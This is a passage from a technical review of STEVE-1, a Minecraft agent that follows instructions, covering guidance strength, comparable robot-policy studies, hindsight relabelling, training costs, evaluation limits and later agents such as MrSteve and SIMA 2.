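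Lifshitz and colleagues measured none of these against λ. Item counts don't capture them, since an agent can collect the same number of logs while jerking the camera about or dying right after the last one. As indirect evidence, their agent collected fewer logs when given an unrelated goal, such as breaking a flower, than VPT does with no goal. Following one goal therefore suppresses other parts of the default behaviour. A user who wants flowers probably doesn't mind missing the logs, but the same suppression could affect searching or self-defence. These tests used a fixed λ of 6 or 7, so they don't separate the effect of guidance from that of the goal.

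Other projects on game agents also put the instruction first. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, describe SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in more than ten 3D environments. They distinguish following instructions from "generating plausible behavior", the aim of some earlier game agents. Commercial games can't report whether an agent has completed an arbitrary request, so the SIMA team has people judge some of the recordings. It would be practical to have the same judges rate how natural the play looks, which item counts don't measure.

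*ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how smoothly a robot arm reached for a strawberry with and without classifier-free guidance. The average change from one motor command to the next was 1.31 radians per second without guidance and 1.33 with it. A measure of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, went from 1.35 to 1.32 thousand radians per second cubed. Both differences are within the variation between repeated runs. This suggests that guidance towards an instruction needn't make movements jerky, but the experiment tested only one guidance strength, and higher settings could still produce rougher movement. Reaching for a strawberry is also very different from playing Minecraft.

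### Where more guidance brings less obedience

A higher λ pushes the agent harder towards whatever the policy associates with the goal embedding. This can differ from what the user asked for, so raising λ does not always make the agent follow the request more closely.

The goal embedding may be wrong or vague. Suppose the user wants the agent to hit a cow, but the embedding represents only "hit an animal". By default, the agent walks past the animals 90% of the time, approaches a nearby sheep 7% of the time and approaches a cow 3% of the time. Conditioning on the goal makes both animals five times as likely, which gives 35% for the sheep and 15% for the cow. With guidance at λ = 6, the agent almost always approaches an animal, and guidance has doubled both the mistakes, to 70%, and the successes, to 30%. A count of cows hit would show an improvement, even if the user cares about the sheep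 and finds the result worse.

A slight bias in the embedding makes this worse. If the goal multiplies the sheep's probability by 6 and the cow's by 5, guidance raises the ratio of 1.2 to the seventh power, and the agent chooses the sheep 89% of the time. Similarly, if the goal clip ends with a half-broken block still in place, guidance makes the agent more consistently avoid breaking it.

Guidance can also suppress default behaviour that the task needs. An agent that has to find a tree should mostly run and look around, which VPT already does. With exact estimates, guidance would preserve this behaviour when nothing in view shows where the trees are, because no action would make the goal much more likely and all the ratios would be close to 1. But a network's estimates are never exact. If the policy overestimates one action's ratio by 10% and underestimates another's by 10%, λ = 6 changes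 the odds between them by a factor of four, and the agent favours the overestimated action instead of exploring.

STEVE-1 is especially prone to such errors when it has to search, because every training goal lay at most ten seconds ahead. Its training data had no examples in which the goal was a tree and the player needed a minute to find one. The policy may therefore associate the goal with the last few seconds before the outcome, such as looking up and punching, even when there is nothing to punch. Guidance would strengthen that association. STEVE-1 did worse than VPT with no goal on GROOT-2's hunting tasks, and rerunning them at several values of λ would show how much guidance contributes to that result.

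### Evidence from robots

Researchers have examined the conflict between instructions and habits more closely in robots than in Minecraft. The robots' policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

#### When the scene gives the task away

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained such a model on a simulated humanoid robot without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials (44.7% in the paper's results table) on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The instructions added so little because the model could infer the task from the scene. For example, if a can stood next to an open drawer, the task was to put the can in the drawer.

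The result changes when one scene allows several tasks. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the model without instructions scored between 86% and 99.6% on three groups of tasks with one task per scene. On the remaining group, where several tasks shared the same bowls, stove and drawer, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% with instructions. So the 44.6% result is mainly a finding about the data. It shows that the robot could often do without the instruction, not that a model trained with instructions ignores them.

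Lian and colleagues express the problem in terms of information. Write $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $v$ for the camera image. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v),$$

where the left side is how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If every scene comes with one instruction, the right side is zero, and imitation can't teach the model to connect instructions with actions. The guidance ratio is then 1 for every action, so there is nothing for guidance to exaggerate.

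In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot policy would follow the picture over the instruction. They trained the policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the picture. Across 100 cases, the robot moved in the requested direction 98% of the time with the original picture, 63% with no picture and 66% with an unrelated picture from the same scene. With a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, the figure fell to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the picture had partly overridden the instruction. This is a severe test because the policy had never met such a conflict in training, but it is also when a user most needs the robot to follow the instruction.

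#### Pushing a robot away from its habits

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, adapted classifier-free guidance to this problem. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, predicts one movement with the instruction and one without, then extrapolates:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

ω corresponds to 1 + λ, but it acts on the movements instead of their log-probabilities. If the arm would move 2 cm to the right without the instruction and 3 cm with it, then ω = 3 moves it 5 cm. This version can therefore produce a movement that neither prediction contained, while STEVE-1's guidance can only change how often the agent picks each available action.

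To test it, Fang and colleagues kept LIBERO's scenes but gave the robots other feasible instructions, for example to pick up an object that had been part of the background in training. The table gives averages in percent over four groups of such tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub> are existing robot policies. The prediction without an instruction came from the policy with the text removed or from a separate model trained on images alone.

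| Policy | Source of the prediction without an instruction | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the familiar task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| | Same policy | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| | Separate model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | Same policy | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
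| | Separate model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

Guidance helped both robots, but it was better at reducing the familiar behaviour than at producing the requested one. With the separate model, OpenVLA-OFT completed the familiar task 37.6 percentage points less often, but the requested task only 1.7 points more often. In much of the difference, the robot completed neither task. An evaluation that measured only the drop in the familiar task would have greatly overstated how well the robot followed instructions.

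Increasing ω made the robots rely less on the scene, but past a certain point it also made them handle objects less accurately. The best settings were 1.5 for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. These λ values are far below STEVE-1's 6 or 7, though the scales aren't directly comparable because guidance acts on movements in the robots and on log-probabilities in STEVE-1. In both cases, performance falls when guidance is increased beyond its best value. For the robots, at least part of the reason is clear, because their aim gets worse.

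Guidance also couldn't supply a missing skill. On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π<sub>0.5</sub> with 20 demonstrations of a familiar task and up to two of each alternative. On three of the four alternatives, the robot failed all ten trials when it had seen no demonstrations of the task, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations, guidance raised successes out of ten from 4 to 8 on one of these tasks and from 2 to 5 on another, and left the third at 8. On the fourth alternative, placing a cup on a plate, the robot succeeded 3 times without demonstrations, and guidance raised this to 8. STEVE-1 should face the same limit. If neither VPT nor the further training taught the agent to shear a sheep, no value of λ will make it do so reliably.

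Fang and colleagues report a result that contradicts STEVE-1's. When they trained π<sub>0.5</sub> with randomly dropped instructions, as the standard recipe requires, it did much worse. On one group of tasks, it touched the requested object in only 9.5% of trials even with guidance, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy without guidance. They explain that dropping the instruction weakened its influence on the policy.

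The difference from STEVE-1 probably comes from the data. In robot recordings, the scene nearly reveals the task, so a model trained with the instruction sometimes dropped can learn to act without it. In STEVE-1's recordings, similar views of a field precede many different clips, so the goal remains useful whenever the policy is given one. Dropping instructions doesn't always harm robot models, though. Park and colleagues dropped them 10% of the time in their own experiment, and guidance then raised average success over two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks from 38.8% to 42.5%.

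#### Guidance away from clumsy movement

What guidance achieves depends on what it pushes away from. Park and colleagues wanted smoother movements, so they replaced the prediction without an instruction with one from a deliberately damaged copy of the policy. Their robot plans a short series of movements at once, and layers in its network let each movement take the others into account. In the damaged copy, three of these layers no longer pass information between movements, so the series becomes uncoordinated. The rest of the formula stays the same:

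$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid o,\ell) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o,\ell)\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{damaged}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right]^{\lambda},$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes. The damaged copy receives the same instruction, so the ratio measures coordination and says nothing about obedience.

At λ = 3, the average change between commands fell from 1.31 to 1.13 radians per second, and average success rose from 38.8% to 53.6%. In the strawberry task, where the ordinary robot often knocked the fruit away, success rose from 43.6% to 74.4%. Smoothness and obedience can therefore be adjusted separately, and a robot may need both adjustments. Very high settings reduced success here too.

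Park and colleagues conclude that coordinated movement matters more for handling objects than following the goal. The design of their experiment favours that conclusion, because each policy for the real robot was trained on a single task and hardly needed the instruction to know what to do. For the same reason, it's unclear why ordinary guidance helped on those tasks. STEVE-1 chooses one action at a time, so it has no planned series of actions to disrupt. A version of the method for Minecraft would therefore need a different kind of damaged copy, perhaps one with very little memory.

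#### Strengthening the instruction during training

Guidance roughly doubles the calculation for every action. Fang and colleagues measured delays 1.6 to 1.7 times as long, and the separate model nearly doubled the memory their robot needed. LangForce avoids this cost by working on the same ratio during training. Its objective rewards a high value of

$$\log \pi(a \mid v,\ell) - \log p(a \mid v),$$

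the logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, this is large when the action reveals something about the instruction that the image doesn't. In practice, the model tries to reconstruct the instruction from the image and an internal summary of the planned action. During use, only the branch that receives the instruction runs.

Average success on the 24 tabletop tasks rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training recordings, it rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The internal summary alone accounted for 2.3 points of the SimplerEnv gain, so most of that gain came from the new objective. Unlike guidance, this method fixes the balance between the instruction and natural behaviour during training, so a user can't adjust it afterwards.

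Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution and recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible. STEVE-1's relabelling produces such data without anyone planning it. A player who reaches a tree may chop it, climb it or walk past, and relabelling uses whichever happens as the goal, so similar views are paired with different goals. The recordings still lean towards what players usually do, but they contain the alternatives that guidance needs.

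## What the method saves and what it achieves

STEVE-1's gameplay counts as unlabelled because people described only 0.06% of it in words. But people had supplied plenty of other information, and most of that was already public when Lifshitz and colleagues began.

| Ingredient | Amount | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips for the prior | 2,000 clips, or 27 minutes of play | A written instruction for each clip |
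| Contractor gameplay | 39 million frames, or about 540 hours | The play itself, with all key presses and mouse movements |
| Generated gameplay | 15 million frames, or about 210 hours | Nothing new, but the VPT agents that played had learned from people |
| VPT's pretraining | 70,000 hours of web video | The play, 1,962 hours of contractor recordings for inferring actions, and 8,800 hand-labelled frames for filtering the videos |
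| MineCLIP's training | 640,000 snippets, or about 2,800 hours of video | The players' narration |

Hand-set rewards also influenced the generated gameplay. Two of the five VPT agents that produced it had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

Lifshitz and colleagues made only 2,000 labels by hand, which took a few hours. Goals are 107.5 steps apart on average, so labelling every goal in one pass through the data would require about 500,000 written labels. If the 2,000 labels took five hours, 500,000 would take 1,250 hours and cost $25,000 at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its contractors. Relabelling with MineCLIP vectors avoids this expense.

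The method still depends on recorded actions, which cost money to collect. At $20 an hour, the 540 hours of contractor play cost about $10,800 in wages, which OpenAI paid before releasing the recordings. Repeating the method in another game would require similar recordings, as well as a pretrained policy and a video-text model for that game. Lifshitz and colleagues chose Minecraft because it already had both models, and they expect such models to become available in other domains.

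### What the $60 covers

Lifshitz and colleagues put the cost of training at $60, the price of renting one machine with eight A10G graphics processors for 12 hours at Amazon's spot prices in May 2023. (Spot prices are reduced rates for spare capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice.) They also report training the main agent on four processors of a different type, so the $60 is probably the price of an equivalent run.

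The $60 figure excludes VPT's pretraining. The half-billion-parameter version of VPT took about 156,000 processor-hours to pretrain, compared with 96 for the $60 run. STEVE-1 started from a smaller version, and Lifshitz and colleagues estimate that their own training added about 1% to the compute already used. The $60 also excludes MineCLIP's training, the generated gameplay, the labellers' time and the experiments with other settings. The tests of different gap lengths and starting weights alone took at least 880 million further frames, 5.5 times as many as the final run, and would have cost about $330 at the same rate.

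So making VPT follow instructions costs $60 once everything else is available and the right settings are known. That is still cheap compared with the earlier attempt using captions, in which Baker and colleagues trained a VPT model of similar size for four passes over 17,000 hours of captioned video. That training used 4.9 billion frames, about 31 times as many as STEVE-1's 160 million, and their agent followed instructions less well.

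### The results in 2023

Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 written instructions and compared it with two versions of VPT. The table shows how much STEVE-1 collected, or how far it travelled, as a multiple of VPT's result.

| Measure | Compared with VPT without a goal | Compared with text-conditioned VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance | 4.3 | 2.2 |

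The factor of 75 is so high because VPT without a goal hardly ever collects dirt. STEVE-1 averaged 26.7 blocks with its best instruction, so VPT must have averaged less than half a block. VPT had no reason to collect dirt, so this column mostly measures the effect of giving any instruction at all.

The comparison with text-conditioned VPT is more informative because both agents received an instruction. STEVE-1 collected several times as much as VPT in half the time. However, Lifshitz and colleagues could try several wordings for STEVE-1, whereas they took VPT's results from the sentences in Baker and colleagues' paper.

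#### Twelve of thirteen tasks

Lifshitz and colleagues also report that STEVE-1 can "robustly" complete 12 of 13 tasks, but they don't define "robustly". The 13 tasks are the 11 short ones plus two longer ones, building a tower and making wooden planks. STEVE-1 built the tower in 50% of attempts, which most users wouldn't call robust, and made the planks in 70%. The 12 tasks must include at least one of these two.

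The samples were also small. If a task succeeds in 5 of 10 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Ten episodes are enough to show that an agent told to get dirt collects more of it than one told to break a flower, but too few to show that one version of the agent is slightly better than another.

The visual goals had an advantage besides being chosen by hand, because the clips came from the gameplay used to train the policy. The agent may therefore have trained on very similar goal embeddings. It still had to act in new worlds, but the tests don't show how it would respond to a clip a user had just recorded.

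#### Scoring with the model that sets the goals

For tasks such as swimming or opening the inventory, MineCLIP supplied both the goal and the score, which is partly circular. If MineCLIP gives nearly the same vector to swimming and to standing in shallow water, an agent given the goal of swimming could stand in the water and get an excellent score. Taking the minimum over 3,000 steps makes the test even easier, because a brief resemblance is enough.

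The item counts and distances avoid the circularity, as does the researchers' manual check of the videos. The manual check broadly agreed with the MineCLIP scores, which is good evidence that the scores weren't just an artefact.

The researchers acknowledge that their manual check is subjective, and they don't report hiding the goals from the judges. The check also covered only episodes with goal clips, so it doesn't validate the MineCLIP scores for written instructions.

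STEVE-1 did worse in later tests by other groups. It succeeded in about a fifth of trials on GROOT-2's 100 tasks, and in at most 5.5% of episodes when Seo and Yoon asked it to find and act on a specified target. Those tasks were harder and often unlike what it was trained to do. In the 2023 results, STEVE-1 carried out common early-game activities on request better than any earlier agent with the same controls.

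### How much of the ability came from VPT

To find out how much pretraining helped STEVE-1, Lifshitz and colleagues trained four policies for 100 million frames each. One started from random weights and one from the original VPT. The other two started from VPT models trained further, one on early-game video and the other by reinforcement learning.

The policy that started from random weights learned to collect dirt fairly well but, unlike the pretrained policies, couldn't find and chop down trees. The pretrained policy that had trained by reinforcement learning performed best overall and was noticeably better at crafting and chopping. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute this to the very large amount of compute used to train it. They conclude that most of STEVE-1's capabilities come from pretraining.

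The experiment supports this for the harder skills, but the result for dirt shows that relabelling can also teach a simple skill from scratch. The comparison was also very uneven, because the policy that started from random weights had less than two passes through 750 hours of play, while VPT had learned from 70,000 hours. With more relabelled gameplay, the policy that started from random weights might have learned to chop trees as well.

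Relabelling added the ability to choose between skills. The best evidence comes from changing the instruction while keeping the policy fixed. STEVE-1 collected 38 times as much dirt when given the long instruction to collect dirt as when told to break a flower. VPT's skill can't explain the difference, because both tests used the same weights.

A useful control would be to train VPT further on the same 54 million frames without goals. This would show how much the agent improved just by imitating more gameplay. Without it, the comparison between STEVE-1 and VPT mixes the effect of the goals with the effect of the extra gameplay.

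#### Does more data help?

Lifshitz and colleagues also tested the policy at different points in its training, using goal clips so that the prior was not involved. Seed collection and distance travelled improved little after 20 million frames. Wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until 60 million frames, then rose quickly. No task got worse with more training.

They suggest that distance travelled levels off because VPT already runs around by default. That doesn't explain why seed collection also levels off, since the agent was still far from its best possible performance. They expect larger models and datasets to do better.

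The curves show that longer training helps with wood and dirt, but they are weaker evidence that a larger dataset would help. The gameplay contains only 54 million frames, so the gains after 60 million frames of training came from repeating the same recordings. Each pass pairs the actions with different goals but adds no new play. To test whether more recordings help, one would need to vary their number and keep the length of training fixed.

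### Longer tasks

STEVE-1 rarely succeeded when Lifshitz and colleagues asked it directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. Both tasks need materials that the agent doesn't have at the start. It would have to gather them first, but it was trained only to reach goals at most ten seconds away.

The researchers therefore divided each task into two goals, a method called prompt chaining. For the first 1,500 steps (75 seconds), the agent received a clip of someone collecting dirt, and for the next 1,500, a clip of someone building a tower. It now succeeded 50% of the time. For planks, it received a clip of breaking wood and then one of crafting, and succeeded 70% of the time. In both tasks, the agent changed its behaviour soon after the goal changed, as packed hindsight relabelling had trained it to do.

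Success with chained goals rose steadily as training went on. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that this is because a chain works only if every part does. If the parts succeed independently with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If each part succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of two parts succeeds 64% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 11% of the time. Chaining is therefore less promising for obtaining a diamond, which takes around 24,000 steps. Even if every goal lasted as long as the longest gap in training, the task would require 120 goals in a row. A controller can often retry a failed part, which improves the odds but takes time.

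The switch after 1,500 steps was also fixed in advance, and a person chose the goals and their order. STEVE-1 can't detect when it has enough dirt, so something else has to trigger the switch to the next goal.

#### Language models as planners

A language model can do the planning. It has learned from text that a wooden pickaxe requires planks and sticks, and can write a list of steps, such as "chop a tree" and "make wooden planks". But it can't press keys 20 times a second, so it needs a controller that turns each step into actions. Earlier planners had mostly used scripts or policies trained for particular tasks.

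In *MrSteve*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2024) describe STEVE-1 as the most widely used controller of this kind in Minecraft. This is probably because it accepts free-form text, so the planner's sentences can be used directly, it uses the same controls as a person, and its weights and code are public. Some researchers have kept the controller but replaced its prior. *MineDreamer* (2024) generates a picture of each step's outcome from the instruction and the agent's current view, then uses that picture as STEVE-1's goal. This addresses a limitation of STEVE-1's prior, which doesn't take into account what is on the screen.

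A planner can't make up for a controller that keeps failing at individual steps, and Park and colleagues argue that these failures had become the main bottleneck. They blame STEVE-1's short memory. Its transformer keeps internal states for only the last 128 frames, or about six seconds. If the agent passes a cow while looking for a tree, and the planner later sets the goal of getting beef, STEVE-1 has no record of the cow and has to search from scratch.

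#### What MrSteve added

MrSteve keeps STEVE-1 as it is and adds a memory, an exploration method and a navigation policy. The memory stores the MineCLIP vector of the latest 16 frames, along with the time, the agent's position and the direction it is facing. When a new task arrives, MrSteve works as follows:

1. It compares a short text, such as "near cow", with the stored vectors.
2. If a stored vector matches well enough, the navigation policy takes the agent back to where it recorded that vector and turns the camera to the same angle.
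3. STEVE-1 takes over with an instruction such as "kill cow".
4. If nothing matches, the agent heads for the part of the map it has visited least.

MrSteve searches its memory again every 30 seconds in case the first match was wrong. It searches with one text and acts on another because MineCLIP learned from descriptions of what players do. "Obtain water bucket" therefore matches a clip of someone filling a bucket better than a clip of someone walking past a lake, even though the lake clip is the useful memory.

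MrSteve groups its memories by place, then groups those from each place by how similar they look. When the memory is full, it deletes the oldest memory from the largest group. Park and colleagues compared this with grouping by place or appearance alone. In one test, the agent saw burning zombies and stayed there after they had disappeared. An agent that grouped memories only by place lost its memory of the zombies and found its way back to the spot in about 60% of episodes. In another test, the agent had to return to the first of two similar houses. An agent that grouped memories only by appearance confused the houses and succeeded about half the time. MrSteve had high success rates in both tests.

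The clearest evidence that memory helps comes from tasks in which the agent had to find something rare, collect something common and then find the rare thing again. MrSteve was much faster the second time, while STEVE-1 took about as long as it had the first time, and sometimes longer. In a test of about seven hours of play, MrSteve completed more than 80 tasks, while no agent without a memory organised by place completed more than about 50.

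MrSteve improved exploration as well as memory. In five minutes on an unfamiliar map, it covered 84% of the area, compared with 51% for STEVE-1 told to "go explore". This helps MrSteve find things the first time, before it has anything useful to remember. An agent with a memory but a poorer exploration method did worse than MrSteve.

The tests also simplified the game. The agent received its exact coordinates and the necessary tools, faced no hostile monsters, and never had to craft or go underground. Park and colleagues note that exact positions would be hard to obtain on a robot. Still, MrSteve's design suits STEVE-1's strengths well. STEVE-1 can hit a cow that is close by and in view, and MrSteve moves the agent to such a position before handing control to STEVE-1.

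### Written hindsight labels

STEVE-1 labels gameplay with vectors because written descriptions were expensive. Lifshitz and colleagues discuss an earlier method, DIAL (2022), that added written instructions to robot recordings after the fact, using a version of CLIP to choose them from a list of candidates. A language model can now write the description itself from a whole recording, in video or text form.

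Written labels can describe the order of events or what a player avoided, which a 16-frame clip usually can't show. They also let the policy train on text, the same kind of input that users provide, so it doesn't need a prior to turn text into a clip vector.

Having a language model describe the goals instead would cost more and could introduce errors. Labelling every goal in one pass through STEVE-1's data would take about 500,000 descriptions. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $500, eight times as much as STEVE-1's training. A language model can also describe an event that never happened. A MineCLIP vector can omit things but can't make this error, because it comes from the frames themselves.

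#### Labels from text descriptions in Craftax

*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests written labels in Craftax. The agent tries to follow an instruction and usually fails. A language model with 8 billion parameters then reads a step-by-step account of the attempt and proposes instructions that fit it. The agent learns from these by reinforcement learning and practises some of them in later episodes.

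After 10 million steps, the agent trained with this method succeeded in 33.1% of attempts, averaged over the game's 22 standard tasks. It completed about ten of the tasks at least occasionally, while agents trained with the other methods completed fewer than four. It placed a crafting table in 95.8% of attempts and made a wooden pickaxe in 76.6%, which the others never learned to do. Even the method that used the game's true success signal, which should have been hard to beat, did worse, because an agent that almost never succeeds can learn very little from that signal. The written labels made failed attempts useful as examples of what the agent had done instead.

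Craftax is a much easier setting than Minecraft video. At every step, the language model received a sentence listing what was nearby and what the agent was carrying, so it never had to interpret pixels. Zhang and colleagues also added instructions from hand-written rules, because the model sometimes generated misleading ones.

Written labels did not remove the need for embeddings either. The system counted an instruction as completed when the cosine similarity between an embedding of the instruction and an embedding of what had just happened exceeded a threshold. A low threshold sped up early learning but rewarded partly completed tasks, while a high one slowed learning at first but gave clearer feedback. Training STEVE-1 requires no such threshold because it does not involve checking whether the player reached the goal.

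#### Labels from robot videos

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write labels from video. Their robot policies had already learned some tasks from demonstrations with instructions. The researchers wanted to teach them new tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The standard method they used, GRPO, has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and compares the results. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the score

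$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Training makes actions with positive scores more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the robot learns nothing.

Suppose the instruction was to put a green container in a bowl, but in two of eight attempts the robot put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. The vision-language model generates a new instruction, "put the tape in the bowl", from a video of one of these two failures, then scores all eight attempts against it. The two tape attempts now score about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58, so the group has become useful for training.

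On simulated tasks with new instructions, this method reached GRPO's final performance after about 6 rounds of training instead of 30. On a real robot arm, success at one new task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The real-robot result comes from only one task, and a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

The labels have to be correct for this to work. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups on a microwave-closing task and left everything else the same, success fell from 94% to 0%. They therefore give the model a list of the objects in the scene, let it answer "Nothing" if the robot only moved about, and let it answer "unsure" when judging success. Removing any of these three features made the method less effective.

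Relabelling also complicates reinforcement learning in a way that it doesn't complicate cloning. The robot chose its actions in response to the old instruction $g$, but the update treats them as responses to the new one, $g'$. An exact correction would multiply the following ratio over all the steps so far:

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)}.$$

If the ratio were 0.9 at every step, the product after 250 steps would be about 4 in a trillion, and the example would have almost no weight. Xu and colleagues found a median product of about 2 in a trillion. They use only the current step's ratio, which introduces a bias but keeps training stable.

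They also tried a method closer to STEVE-1's, in which the policy imitates the relabelled attempts directly. After 20 rounds on one group of tasks, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. This result doesn't rule out imitating relabelled gameplay in other settings, because STEVE-1 learns from recordings of mostly competent people, whereas this policy was imitating its own failures at a new task, and from far fewer examples.

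#### Labels for a whole route

STEVE-1's clips leave out the route to a goal, among other things. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses written labels to describe the route. Its agent follows directions through photorealistic buildings. During training, the agent often takes a wrong turn, after which the original directions no longer match what it sees. A vision-language model takes the whole walk as input and writes directions for the route the agent took. The agent then learns to imitate its own actions, with these new directions as the instruction.

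Because the model may describe something that wasn't there, the system gives each new set of directions a weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to STEVE-1's guidance strength):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}.$$

The first term trains the agent to take the expert's actions under the original directions. The weight on the second term is an average of two CLIP scores. One measures how well the whole text matches the whole video, and the other measures whether the landmarks in the text appear in the frames. If the directions mention a piano that the agent never passed, the weight should fall.

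Kim and colleagues report competitive results with a fraction of the expert demonstrations that other methods use. But their check probably does little to catch directions in the wrong order. The landmark score does not depend on order, and CLIP's sentence vectors are not very sensitive to it. "Pass the sofa, then turn left at the piano" would get nearly the same weight with the sofa and piano swapped.

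### What newer game agents use

Newer generalist game agents mostly train on written instructions. *JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Minecraft agent built from a vision-language model. The researchers first trained the model on Minecraft knowledge and on recognising and locating objects in images, then trained it to output keyboard and mouse actions. They report that it follows instructions for more than 1,000 short tasks, including crafting, smelting and mining, and that the first stage of training helped it beat the best earlier agent by 40%.

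Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on the company's Gemini model and plays many 3D games. It learned from recordings of people playing, with written labels from both people and Gemini. The first SIMA relied on people for its labels. In some sessions, one player gave another instructions. In others, players watched their own recordings and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. This second approach is hindsight relabelling by hand, and Gemini can now do part of that work.

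The choice of written labels probably follows from the choice of model. VPT couldn't process text, so STEVE-1 needed MineCLIP and a prior to connect it to language. An agent built from a vision-language model can already interpret sentences, and training it on clip vectors would make little use of this. Written labels also work across games, while STEVE-1's method would need a video-text model that covers all of them. An agent that processes whole sentences might also follow conditions such as "without harming the sheep", provided that its training labels mention them.

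This shift doesn't show that written labels teach an agent more from the same gameplay, because JARVIS-VLA and SIMA 2 also use much larger models than STEVE-1, and those models were pretrained on text and images. A direct test would be to train two copies of one policy on the same recordings, one with clip vectors as goals and the other with written hindsight labels, and then give both the same instructions.
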